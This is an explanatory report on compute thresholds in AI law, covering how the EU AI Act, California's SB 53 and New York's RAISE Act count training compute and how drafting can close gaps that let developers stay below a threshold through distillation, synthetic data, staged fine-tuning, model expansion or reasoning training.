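# Anti-avoidance drafting for AI rules triggered by training compute

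## Compute thresholds and the ways a numerical trigger can be avoided

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law attaches duties to an AI model. The first to take effect came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York have since passed their own. Developers can avoid a threshold by training with slightly less computation, or by arranging the training so that slightly less counts. Anti-avoidance drafting means writing clauses that still apply when developers do this.

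### What training compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A language model learns by running text through a network, comparing its predictions with the real text and adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside the network. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a large dense transformer, the common design in which every parameter works on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

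C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the text runs forward through the network, and about four more when the corrections run back. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

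The guidelines also allow a hardware-based count, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the same training run takes about 5.1 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. With both methods available, a regulator can check a doubtful token count against the data centre's records.

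Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for capability. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, support this use. As compute grows, along with parameters and data, a model's prediction error on unseen text falls smoothly, but its skill at actual tasks improves less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

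Much of the case for using training compute as a trigger is that developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and, because it tracks spending, a threshold leaves universities and small companies alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends it on such grounds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but warns against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the obvious alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would burden start-ups most. The main objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.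 Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (about April 2024) goes further, arguing that a threshold gives AI developers another reason to reduce compute, which is a cost they already want to cut, whereas banks, which US law regulates partly by size, generally want to grow. It is right about the incentive, but the objection is strongest against a threshold that is used alone and never updated. The EU has not yet updated its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

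### The laws and bills in December 2026

The EU AI Act places two tiers of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

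The 10^25 figure is the threshold for the upper tier. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, under which a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to rebut the presumption in that notification by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

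These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It has started with requests for information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first round of formal requests to 24 August. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

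California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and requires less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every developer of a frontier model (a broadly trained "foundation model" above the threshold) must publish a transparency report before deployment and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

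New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in two versions, and commentary written before April 2026 often describes the superseded one. Governor Hochul signed the first in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, then signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two. The December text barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual outside audits. It also covered models made by distillation, meaning models trained on the outputs of a frontier model. The March text dropped all three provisions and adopted California's definitions, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the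 resulting trigger, which counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid it by using integer arithmetic.

Both states drew on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before training began and yearly audits. In explaining the veto, Newsom questioned whether the cost and number of computations were the right trigger. The bill is still useful to study because it contained clauses on fine-tuned and similar models that the enacted state laws lack.

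| Law or bill | Trigger | Highest penalty | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption), or designation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Wilson Sonsini |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |
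| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distillation from a frontier model | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | Superseded by the March 2026 text | Cooley |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Cooley |
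| California SB 1047 | Compute and cost thresholds | 10% of compute cost, then 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in 2024 | Future of Privacy Forum |

Other states have proposals too, including Michigan, whose proposal the Future of Privacy Forum mentioned in autumn 2025. Federal law could displace all of these state measures. Cooley wrote in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, and that the California and New York statutes would stand until Congress or a court acted.

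### Rules, standards and the pull of a number

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes the legal result in advance by reference to a fact that anyone can check. A standard, such as a ban on dangerous driving, leaves a judgement to the official or court that applies it. Rules are easy to apply and to plan around, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A standard can fit its purpose more closely, but the people subject to it may not know whether they have complied until someone decides their case.

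The EU applies a standard, "high impact capabilities", and treats training compute above 10^25 operations as evidence that a model meets it. A provider can rebut that evidence, and the Commission can designate a model that never reached 10^25. California and New York apply a rule that makes "more than 10^26 operations" part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in either state, however capable it is.

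Developers have a reason to avoid a numerical threshold because all the duties apply as soon as they cross it. A developer that would ideally train at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can drop just under the EU line by giving up about 9% of its compute. Prediction error falls only gradually as compute grows, so the model would be barely worse. If evaluations, incident reporting and exposure to fines would cost more than the lost compute is worth, the developer will stay under the line. A developer that wants 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up about 80% of its compute and will probably comply. Training less therefore appeals mainly to developers close to the threshold. Changing what counts towards the total could also appeal to those well above it, because it might reduce a much larger figure with little loss of quality.

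Under a standard such as "high impact capabilities", a developer cannot avoid regulation by cutting training compute by a tenth, because the cut does not change whether the model has those capabilities.

### One developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer in the earlier calculation trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and declared a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer may have become more efficient. If its previous model, of the same quality, took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nine months of algorithmic progress at the rate quoted above would halve that to 9 × 10^24. The developer would have made the same choice without the AI Act, because using less compute saves money.

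Or it may be avoiding the rule, which means arranging its affairs so that they fall outside the rule's wording but within its purpose. Suppose it had planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Without stating anything false or hiding anything, it trimmed the plan until all the countable compute came to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then made up the lost quality by distillation from a stronger model. The European Commission's guidelines allow it to leave out the stronger model's own training compute.

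The third possibility is evasion, which means breaking the rule by concealment or false reporting. Here the true total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer has left a phase of training out of its records.

The declared figure is the same each time, and it could also be an honest mistake. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the reported value, so the real total behind a good-faith report of 9 × 10^24 can be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

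Whether a developer has evaded a threshold is a question of fact that chip logs or cloud bills can settle. Transformer considers evasion very unlikely at the frontier, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lie to a government about it. That reasoning seems fair for models near 10^26, but it is weaker at the EU's threshold. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 9 × 10^24 costs about ten million dollars, which far more companies can afford and which is much easier to overlook.

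Training logs can't be used to distinguish avoidance from efficiency, because the compute figure is accurate in both cases. The difference is what the developer would have done without the law, and a developer can have mixed motives. An engineering team that picks a cheaper method may welcome both the savings and the reduced paperwork. The distinction may not matter much for public safety, since either way a model with the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch ends up below it. A clause based on capability will cover both cases, including the efficient developer that a clause based on motive would miss, but it will also remove part of the reward for efficiency. The AI Act leans towards capability, since Article 51(3) names "algorithmic improvements" among the reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold.

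Drafters can use five kinds of clause. Counting and aggregation rules determine which operations, training stages, models and companies are included in the total compared with the threshold. Derivative clauses cover a model because it descends from a covered model, for example by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or distillation. Equivalence clauses cover a model because it is about as capable as the covered ones, regardless of its training compute. Designation powers let a regulator apply the duties to a named model or company, and EU law also includes a power to change the threshold itself. Purpose-based anti-abuse clauses disregard steps that a developer took mainly to stay below the threshold, much as general anti-avoidance rules do in tax law.

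## Which computation counts towards a model's total

Comparing a model with a compute threshold requires deciding which operations to count. Most of the computation has usually gone into pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides changes to its parameters. They also run other models to write training data and grade answers. If a law counted only pre-training, a developer could shift work into the other stages and keep an equally capable model below the threshold.

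### The EU's cumulative total

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies its presumption to "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Recital 111 explains that this total includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

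Under that wording, a developer could leave out a fine-tuning stage by arguing that its purpose was to make the model safer, not more capable. The European Commission addresses this in the annex to its guidelines, where it says that providers should count any computation that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters and, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to its capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

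The current guidelines appear to be the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the download page dates 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for the Commission's guidelines on the same page, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. However, the content it describes, including an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for calling a model general-purpose, matches the 2025 text.

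For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts a wider range of computation, which the annex defines through examples.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, as in pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It contributes directly to the model |
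| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes | Discarded samples count too, because the developer needed them to select the rest |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They are purely diagnostic |
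| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | No | The model benefits only through what people learn |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

The rule on existing weights stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one long run into two. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains a second model from the finished weights with another 5 × 10^24. Each run is below 10^25, but the second model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 because it includes both runs.

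The same rule can overcount. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that merging two independently trained models adds their compute without a proportional gain in capability. Some providers routinely merge parallel training branches. A merged model with a total just over 10^25 may therefore be weaker than a model from a single run of that size, and its provider would have to try to rebut the presumption.

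Providers must also count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. Providers can speed up training by using less precise numbers. Without this rule, they could argue that an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as half an operation on 16-bit numbers.

### Private and public synthetic data

Return to the developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and suppose that part of the training text came from a teacher model with 200 billion parameters. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating 5 trillion tokens costs 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps the data private, the cumulative total is:

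9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The student model crosses the EU's threshold unless the data are publicly accessible, in which case the total stays at 9 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply.

Counting discarded samples can put a model over the threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. If the student's developer kept only the best 1 trillion of its 5 trillion tokens, counting those alone would add 4 × 10^23 and bring the total to 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. Counting all 5 trillion would bring the total above it.

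The exclusion for public data looks open to avoidance. It makes sense for a developer that collects text from the internet and cannot tell which parts a model wrote, but much less sense for one that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. As worded, the exclusion applies regardless of who made the data or when they became public, so the student's developer could publish its dataset and subtract 2 × 10^24 from its total. Competitors could then use the data too, which will deter many developers, although one that already gives its models away would lose less by publishing.

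The exclusion for failed experiments could cause a similar problem. A developer might generate its 5 trillion tokens in five runs, use one run and call the other four failed experiments, which would cut the countable compute from 2 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^23. The Commission could reply that the developer needed all five runs to choose the best one, just as it needed all 100 samples. To prove that, the Commission would need records of how the developer chose the run.

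*Training Compute Thresholds* favours lighter rules here. It would count the compute used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model, such as games that it plays against itself, but not the compute used to generate standard datasets that any developer could reuse. It would also excuse developers from tracking in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. The private data in the example make up 18% of the total, so under that approach the developer might well have reported 9 × 10^24. The guidelines contain neither exemption, which makes them harder to avoid but more work to follow.

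Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in a 2025 article with Google DeepMind's policy writers that synthetic data made up about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, whose developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training text. The article describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. This compute can also be hard to count, since a developer that buys text from another company's model may not know that model's size and would have to guess how many operations it used. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing text, and Kimi K2's developers used them to create practice environments with tasks and grading rules. The Commission's general rule on capabilities probably covers these uses, but the annex does not mention them.

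### Estimates and the 30% margin

A provider may choose how to estimate the total, so long as it uses its best judgement. With the 30% margin, the true total behind a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so it could exceed the threshold of 10^25. The margin rules out a true total above the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

The 30% margin applies to the estimate and does not move the threshold. If the provider that reported 8 × 10^24 later finds that it used 1.04 × 10^25, its model meets the presumption in Article 51(2), although having estimated honestly would presumably help it argue against a fine. A provider that has accurately counted 1.04 × 10^25 also cannot report 8 × 10^24 just because the difference is within the margin. That figure would not be its best judgement, and it has to document its method, assumptions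 and uncertainties. The Commission justifies the margin partly by the need to estimate compute before training ends, so 30% seems generous once the run is over and the logs exist.

The difference between estimation methods can be larger than a model's distance from the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on the number of parameters and tokens, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the formula using parameters and tokens gives 9 × 10^24 and the hardware records give 1.26 × 10^25. The experts would require the provider to report both figures and would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The mean here is about 1.06 × 10^25, so the model would be covered. They would also treat a large gap between the two figures as a reason to investigate.

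The Commission requires only one of the two estimates. A provider that had calculated both could hardly maintain that 9 × 10^24 was accurate to within 30%, because that margin allows a true total of at most 1.17 × 10^25. But a provider that likes its first estimate has little reason to calculate the second. Requiring both would be an easy improvement, since any company that trains at this scale already has the hardware records.

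### Later training in US law

Executive Order 14110 required reports on "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it on general text with another 3 × 10^25, and argued that neither stage reached the threshold. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so it would have left the same gap.

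Under section 22757.11(i)(2) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer cannot stay below the compute threshold by splitting training into stages. The total "shall include" the first training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which can be of any size. A developer that trains a model in two stages of 9 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

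California's sentence is much shorter than the EU's annex and leaves more open to dispute. It does not mention synthetic data, merged weights or reward models, and it sets no method of estimation or margin of error. If the student model were scaled up tenfold, to 9 × 10^25 operations of training and 2 × 10^25 of private data generation, the EU's method would give a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In California the total might be only 9 × 10^25, because the developer can argue that generating data is not training. A court could disagree, since "shall include" does not limit the total to the items listed.

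"Material" is also unclear, because SB 53 does not define it for this purpose. It might qualify only the "other" modifications, in which case all fine-tuning counts. But "other material modifications" can also suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must be material to count, and a developer just above the threshold would have an incentive to read it that way.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Act's total includes compute from the original training run and from later training or fine-tuning of a preceding foundation model. The state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make regulations under the Act that might settle some of these questions.

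The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, nearly copies the counting rule in California's SB 53, but refers to any other "substantial modification" where SB 53 refers to "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training compute. A developer that enlarges and retrains a model before release has changed its training rather than its deployment, so it can argue that the extra computation falls outside the definition. The definition suits the bill's disclosure duties, but the counting rule needs a separate definition.

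### A minimum for fine-tuning

Counting all fine-tuning would require regulators to follow more models than they could manage. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training. They would add all rounds of fine-tuning together so that a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work.

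The 15% is meant to mark the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining under another name. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which relates a model's loss (its prediction error on unseen text) to its training compute. They put the standard deviation of the loss in the Chinchilla data at about 1%, so a fall of 2% is very unlikely to be chance. They then assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. If k is the factor by which compute has to grow to cut the loss to 98% of its old value:

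k^(−0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer needs 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The 14.4% figure is more precise than its inputs justify. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same calculation gives about 50%. The Chinchilla law also includes a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the exponent of 0.15 applies only to the rest. Reducing the total loss by 2% therefore takes considerably more than 14.4% extra compute.

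A bigger problem is that a 15% minimum would leave out some of the most effective fine-tuning. The calculation concerns general prediction error, but developers usually fine-tune for particular skills, which can improve with far less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a technique that greatly improved performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

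The 15% rule would also give developers a new threshold to stay under. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 1.2 × 10^25 to fine-tune has a total of 1.02 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 13% of the original compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule would spare small organisations, since training at 10^26 operations costs about $100 million and 15% of that is $15 million. But a 1% minimum would also spare hobbyists and most universities, because they would have to spend $1 million on fine-tuning to reach it. A low minimum like this seems a better way to limit paperwork.

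### Growing a large model from a small one

Developers can also save compute through model expansion. They train a small model, use its parameters to fill part of a larger network, and then train the larger network, which learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of compute. One method saved 22.5% on the language model GPT2-Medium and 44.7% on BERT-Base. Another saved 76% on the image model DeiT-B and 59.9% on a small GPT model. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the range is weak evidence about savings near 10^25 FLOP.

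If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the small model and 6 × 10^24 on the expanded one, an ordinary aggregation rule is enough to count both. The Commission's rule on existing weights expressly covers weights that a developer uses to initialise a new model, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53's reference to a preceding foundation model should have the same effect at that law's higher threshold.

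Aggregation does not help when expanding a smaller model really does lower the total. A model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take 7.5 × 10^24 with a 50% saving, even including the small model, which puts it below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or to 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings.

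That would catch the model in the example, but it amounts to a separate threshold for one technique. Regulators would have to measure the savings from each variant and revise the figure as methods improved. Developers would have a reason to describe their method as something other than expansion. There is also no clear reason why expansion should lower the threshold when better data or a better network design, which save compute just as effectively, do not.

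### Inference and reasoning training

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute, because a model often does better if it produces many answers and picks the best, or works through a problem at length. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a mathematics test on which ten times as many sampled answers helped about as much as five times the training compute. They estimate that a developer can generally cut training compute by a factor of about 100 without losing performance by using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request. For most skills, the gains then level off. In mathematics and coding they continue, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute can make up for cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

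Under one proposal, a regulator would convert extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer ran it at 10^14 FLOP per request, a thousand times more, the regulator would multiply its training compute by 100 and treat it as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

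Pistillo and Villalobos argue that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so developers may not find it worthwhile as a means of avoidance. They add that if more inference can make up for 10,000 times less training compute on coding tasks, regulators would have to watch how people use models trained with as little as 10^22 operations, of which there are hundreds. The cost objection is now much weaker. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was new when they were writing, and companies now sell such models as standard products.

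Counting inference compute would be hard to enforce, partly because of timing. A provider often has to notify the Commission before training ends, whereas customers may decide how much inference to use after release and may change the amount with every request. The EU would also need to alter its definition, because Recital 111 covers only compute used before deployment. The total would still miss other sources of capability. As Epoch AI observes, the same model can do far more with tools such as a coding environment or web search, and these need not add any training compute.

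Developers now use much more inference during training. In reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes long attempts at problems, a checker or reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Commission's general rule counts the computation used for both the attempts and the adjustments, and SB 53 expressly includes reinforcement learning. A provider can still accidentally omit this computation if it calculates its total solely by applying the formula 6 × P × D to its pre-training tokens.

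When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that one common form of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for the largest Llama 3 model. Reasoning training changed the proportions. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, its likely base model. The figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was about 20%.

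In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It estimated that reasoning could soon make up most of the total for the most advanced models. At those rates, reasoning training that began at 10% of pre-training would overtake it in four to seven months. This growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's chips, but by then a rule that left it out would miss much of the total. The EU's exclusion of compute used to train reward models also matters more as reasoning training grows, because better scoring makes that training more effective and a developer can use a lot of compute on reward models without adding to the EU total.

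Counting reasoning compute solves only part of the problem, because an operation of reasoning training currently adds more capability than an operation of pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also uses more inference. None of o1's reasoning training would have counted under the 15% minimum for fine-tuning. Reasoning training equal to 20% of R1-Zero's pre-training compute raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A developer that pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could add the same proportion of reasoning training, report an accurate total of 9.6 × 10^24 and remain below the EU's threshold.

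## What counts as one model and one developer

A law that counts a model's cumulative training compute also has to define when a new version counts as a new model. If every version started from zero, a provider could stay under the threshold by training in instalments and releasing the model after each one. Similarly, a law that measures a developer's spending or revenue has to specify whether to include that of any parents, subsidiaries and partners.

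### The EU's lifecycle rule

The AI Act describes what a general-purpose AI model can do, but not how to tell two models apart. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly in its July 2025 guidelines. A model's lifecycle starts with "the large pre-training run", and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, concludes that a provider's own changes never create a new model. Only a modification by a different company can do that, under separate rules.

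Suppose a provider trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later trains it further with another 5 × 10^24. The total is:

6 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 about four-fifths of the way through the second stage, but the provider has to act earlier. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before pre-training and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the total will pass 10^25, which here is probably when it sets aside the chips for the second stage.

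The second stage came after release, but that seems to give a provider only a weak reason to exclude it under Recital 111, which counts computation "prior to deployment". The recital lists what the total "includes", which leaves room for more, and the second stage comes before deployment of the updated version.

A provider that keeps updating a model will eventually push it over the threshold. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and receives monthly updates of 10^23 would exceed 10^25 in the eleventh month, even if the updates only kept its knowledge current. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a harder case. If models learn continuously during use, a regulator might have to count all the compute used to run them, and the total would then be a much weaker indicator of capability.

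### New runs, branches and merged models

The Commission describes a large pre-training run as the "foundational training run" that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. A provider that starts again from random weights has presumably begun a new model, even if it reuses the old data and product name. Two such runs of 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP would each stay below the threshold. Training that continues from the old weights with an enormous new dataset is harder to classify, because it could be later development of the old model or a new foundational run. The guidelines set no size at which later development becomes a new foundational run.

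Whether a retrained version counts as the same model hardly affects the compute total, since the Commission's rule on existing weights includes the first 6 × 10^24 FLOP either way, but it matters more for deadlines. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to a model's "entire lifecycle". A provider that released its first version in June 2025 could retrain it heavily in 2026, call it the same model and claim the later deadline. The broad reading of "model" that stops providers from restarting the compute count therefore also lets them keep an old release date, at least until August 2027.

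The lifecycle rule is also hard to apply when a provider makes several versions of one base model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10^24 FLOP to train each of five specialised versions. Read literally, the rule treats all five as one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But each version took only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base model's training, and training a version for coding did nothing to improve one for medicine. The Commission's general rule counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests a separate total for each version. That seems the better reading, but the guidelines do not state it explicitly.

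If the provider then merges two of the branches, it has to include the compute used to train both. Adding their totals gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but this counts the shared base twice. Counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The guidelines refer to "the training compute used to train the combined model weights", and the provider trained the base only once, so the lower figure looks right. Because the two readings fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the Commission should add an example to the guidelines.

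It is also unclear which lifecycle a merged model belongs to. If a provider merges two models that it pre-trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the merger counted as later development of both original models, they would also become systemic-risk models, even though their weights have not changed. Treating the merged model as new would avoid this, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a provider's later development does not create new models.

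California has no lifecycle rule. As enacted, SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it does not define that phrase. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report, so in practice they write the test themselves.

### Who the provider is

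Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the definition of "provider" unchanged. A provider can have a model developed for it, so hiring a contractor does not split the compute total. If the contractor trains the model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider adds 5 × 10^24, the provider has a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

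When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though depending on the case it may be the consortium itself. Article 51(2) counts the computation used for a model, whoever carried it out, so the members cannot divide the total among themselves and can dispute only which of them must notify the Commission and bear any fine.

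A developer can also exclude the EU market. If it does so clearly, and another company builds the model into a system it sells in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company that may know little about how much compute the training took.

The guidelines are less clear about related companies. If a sister company continues the training, the lifecycle rule applies only if that company is acting on the provider's behalf. The Commission would look at the facts, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. This test should cover many corporate groups, but companies in the same group do not automatically count as one.

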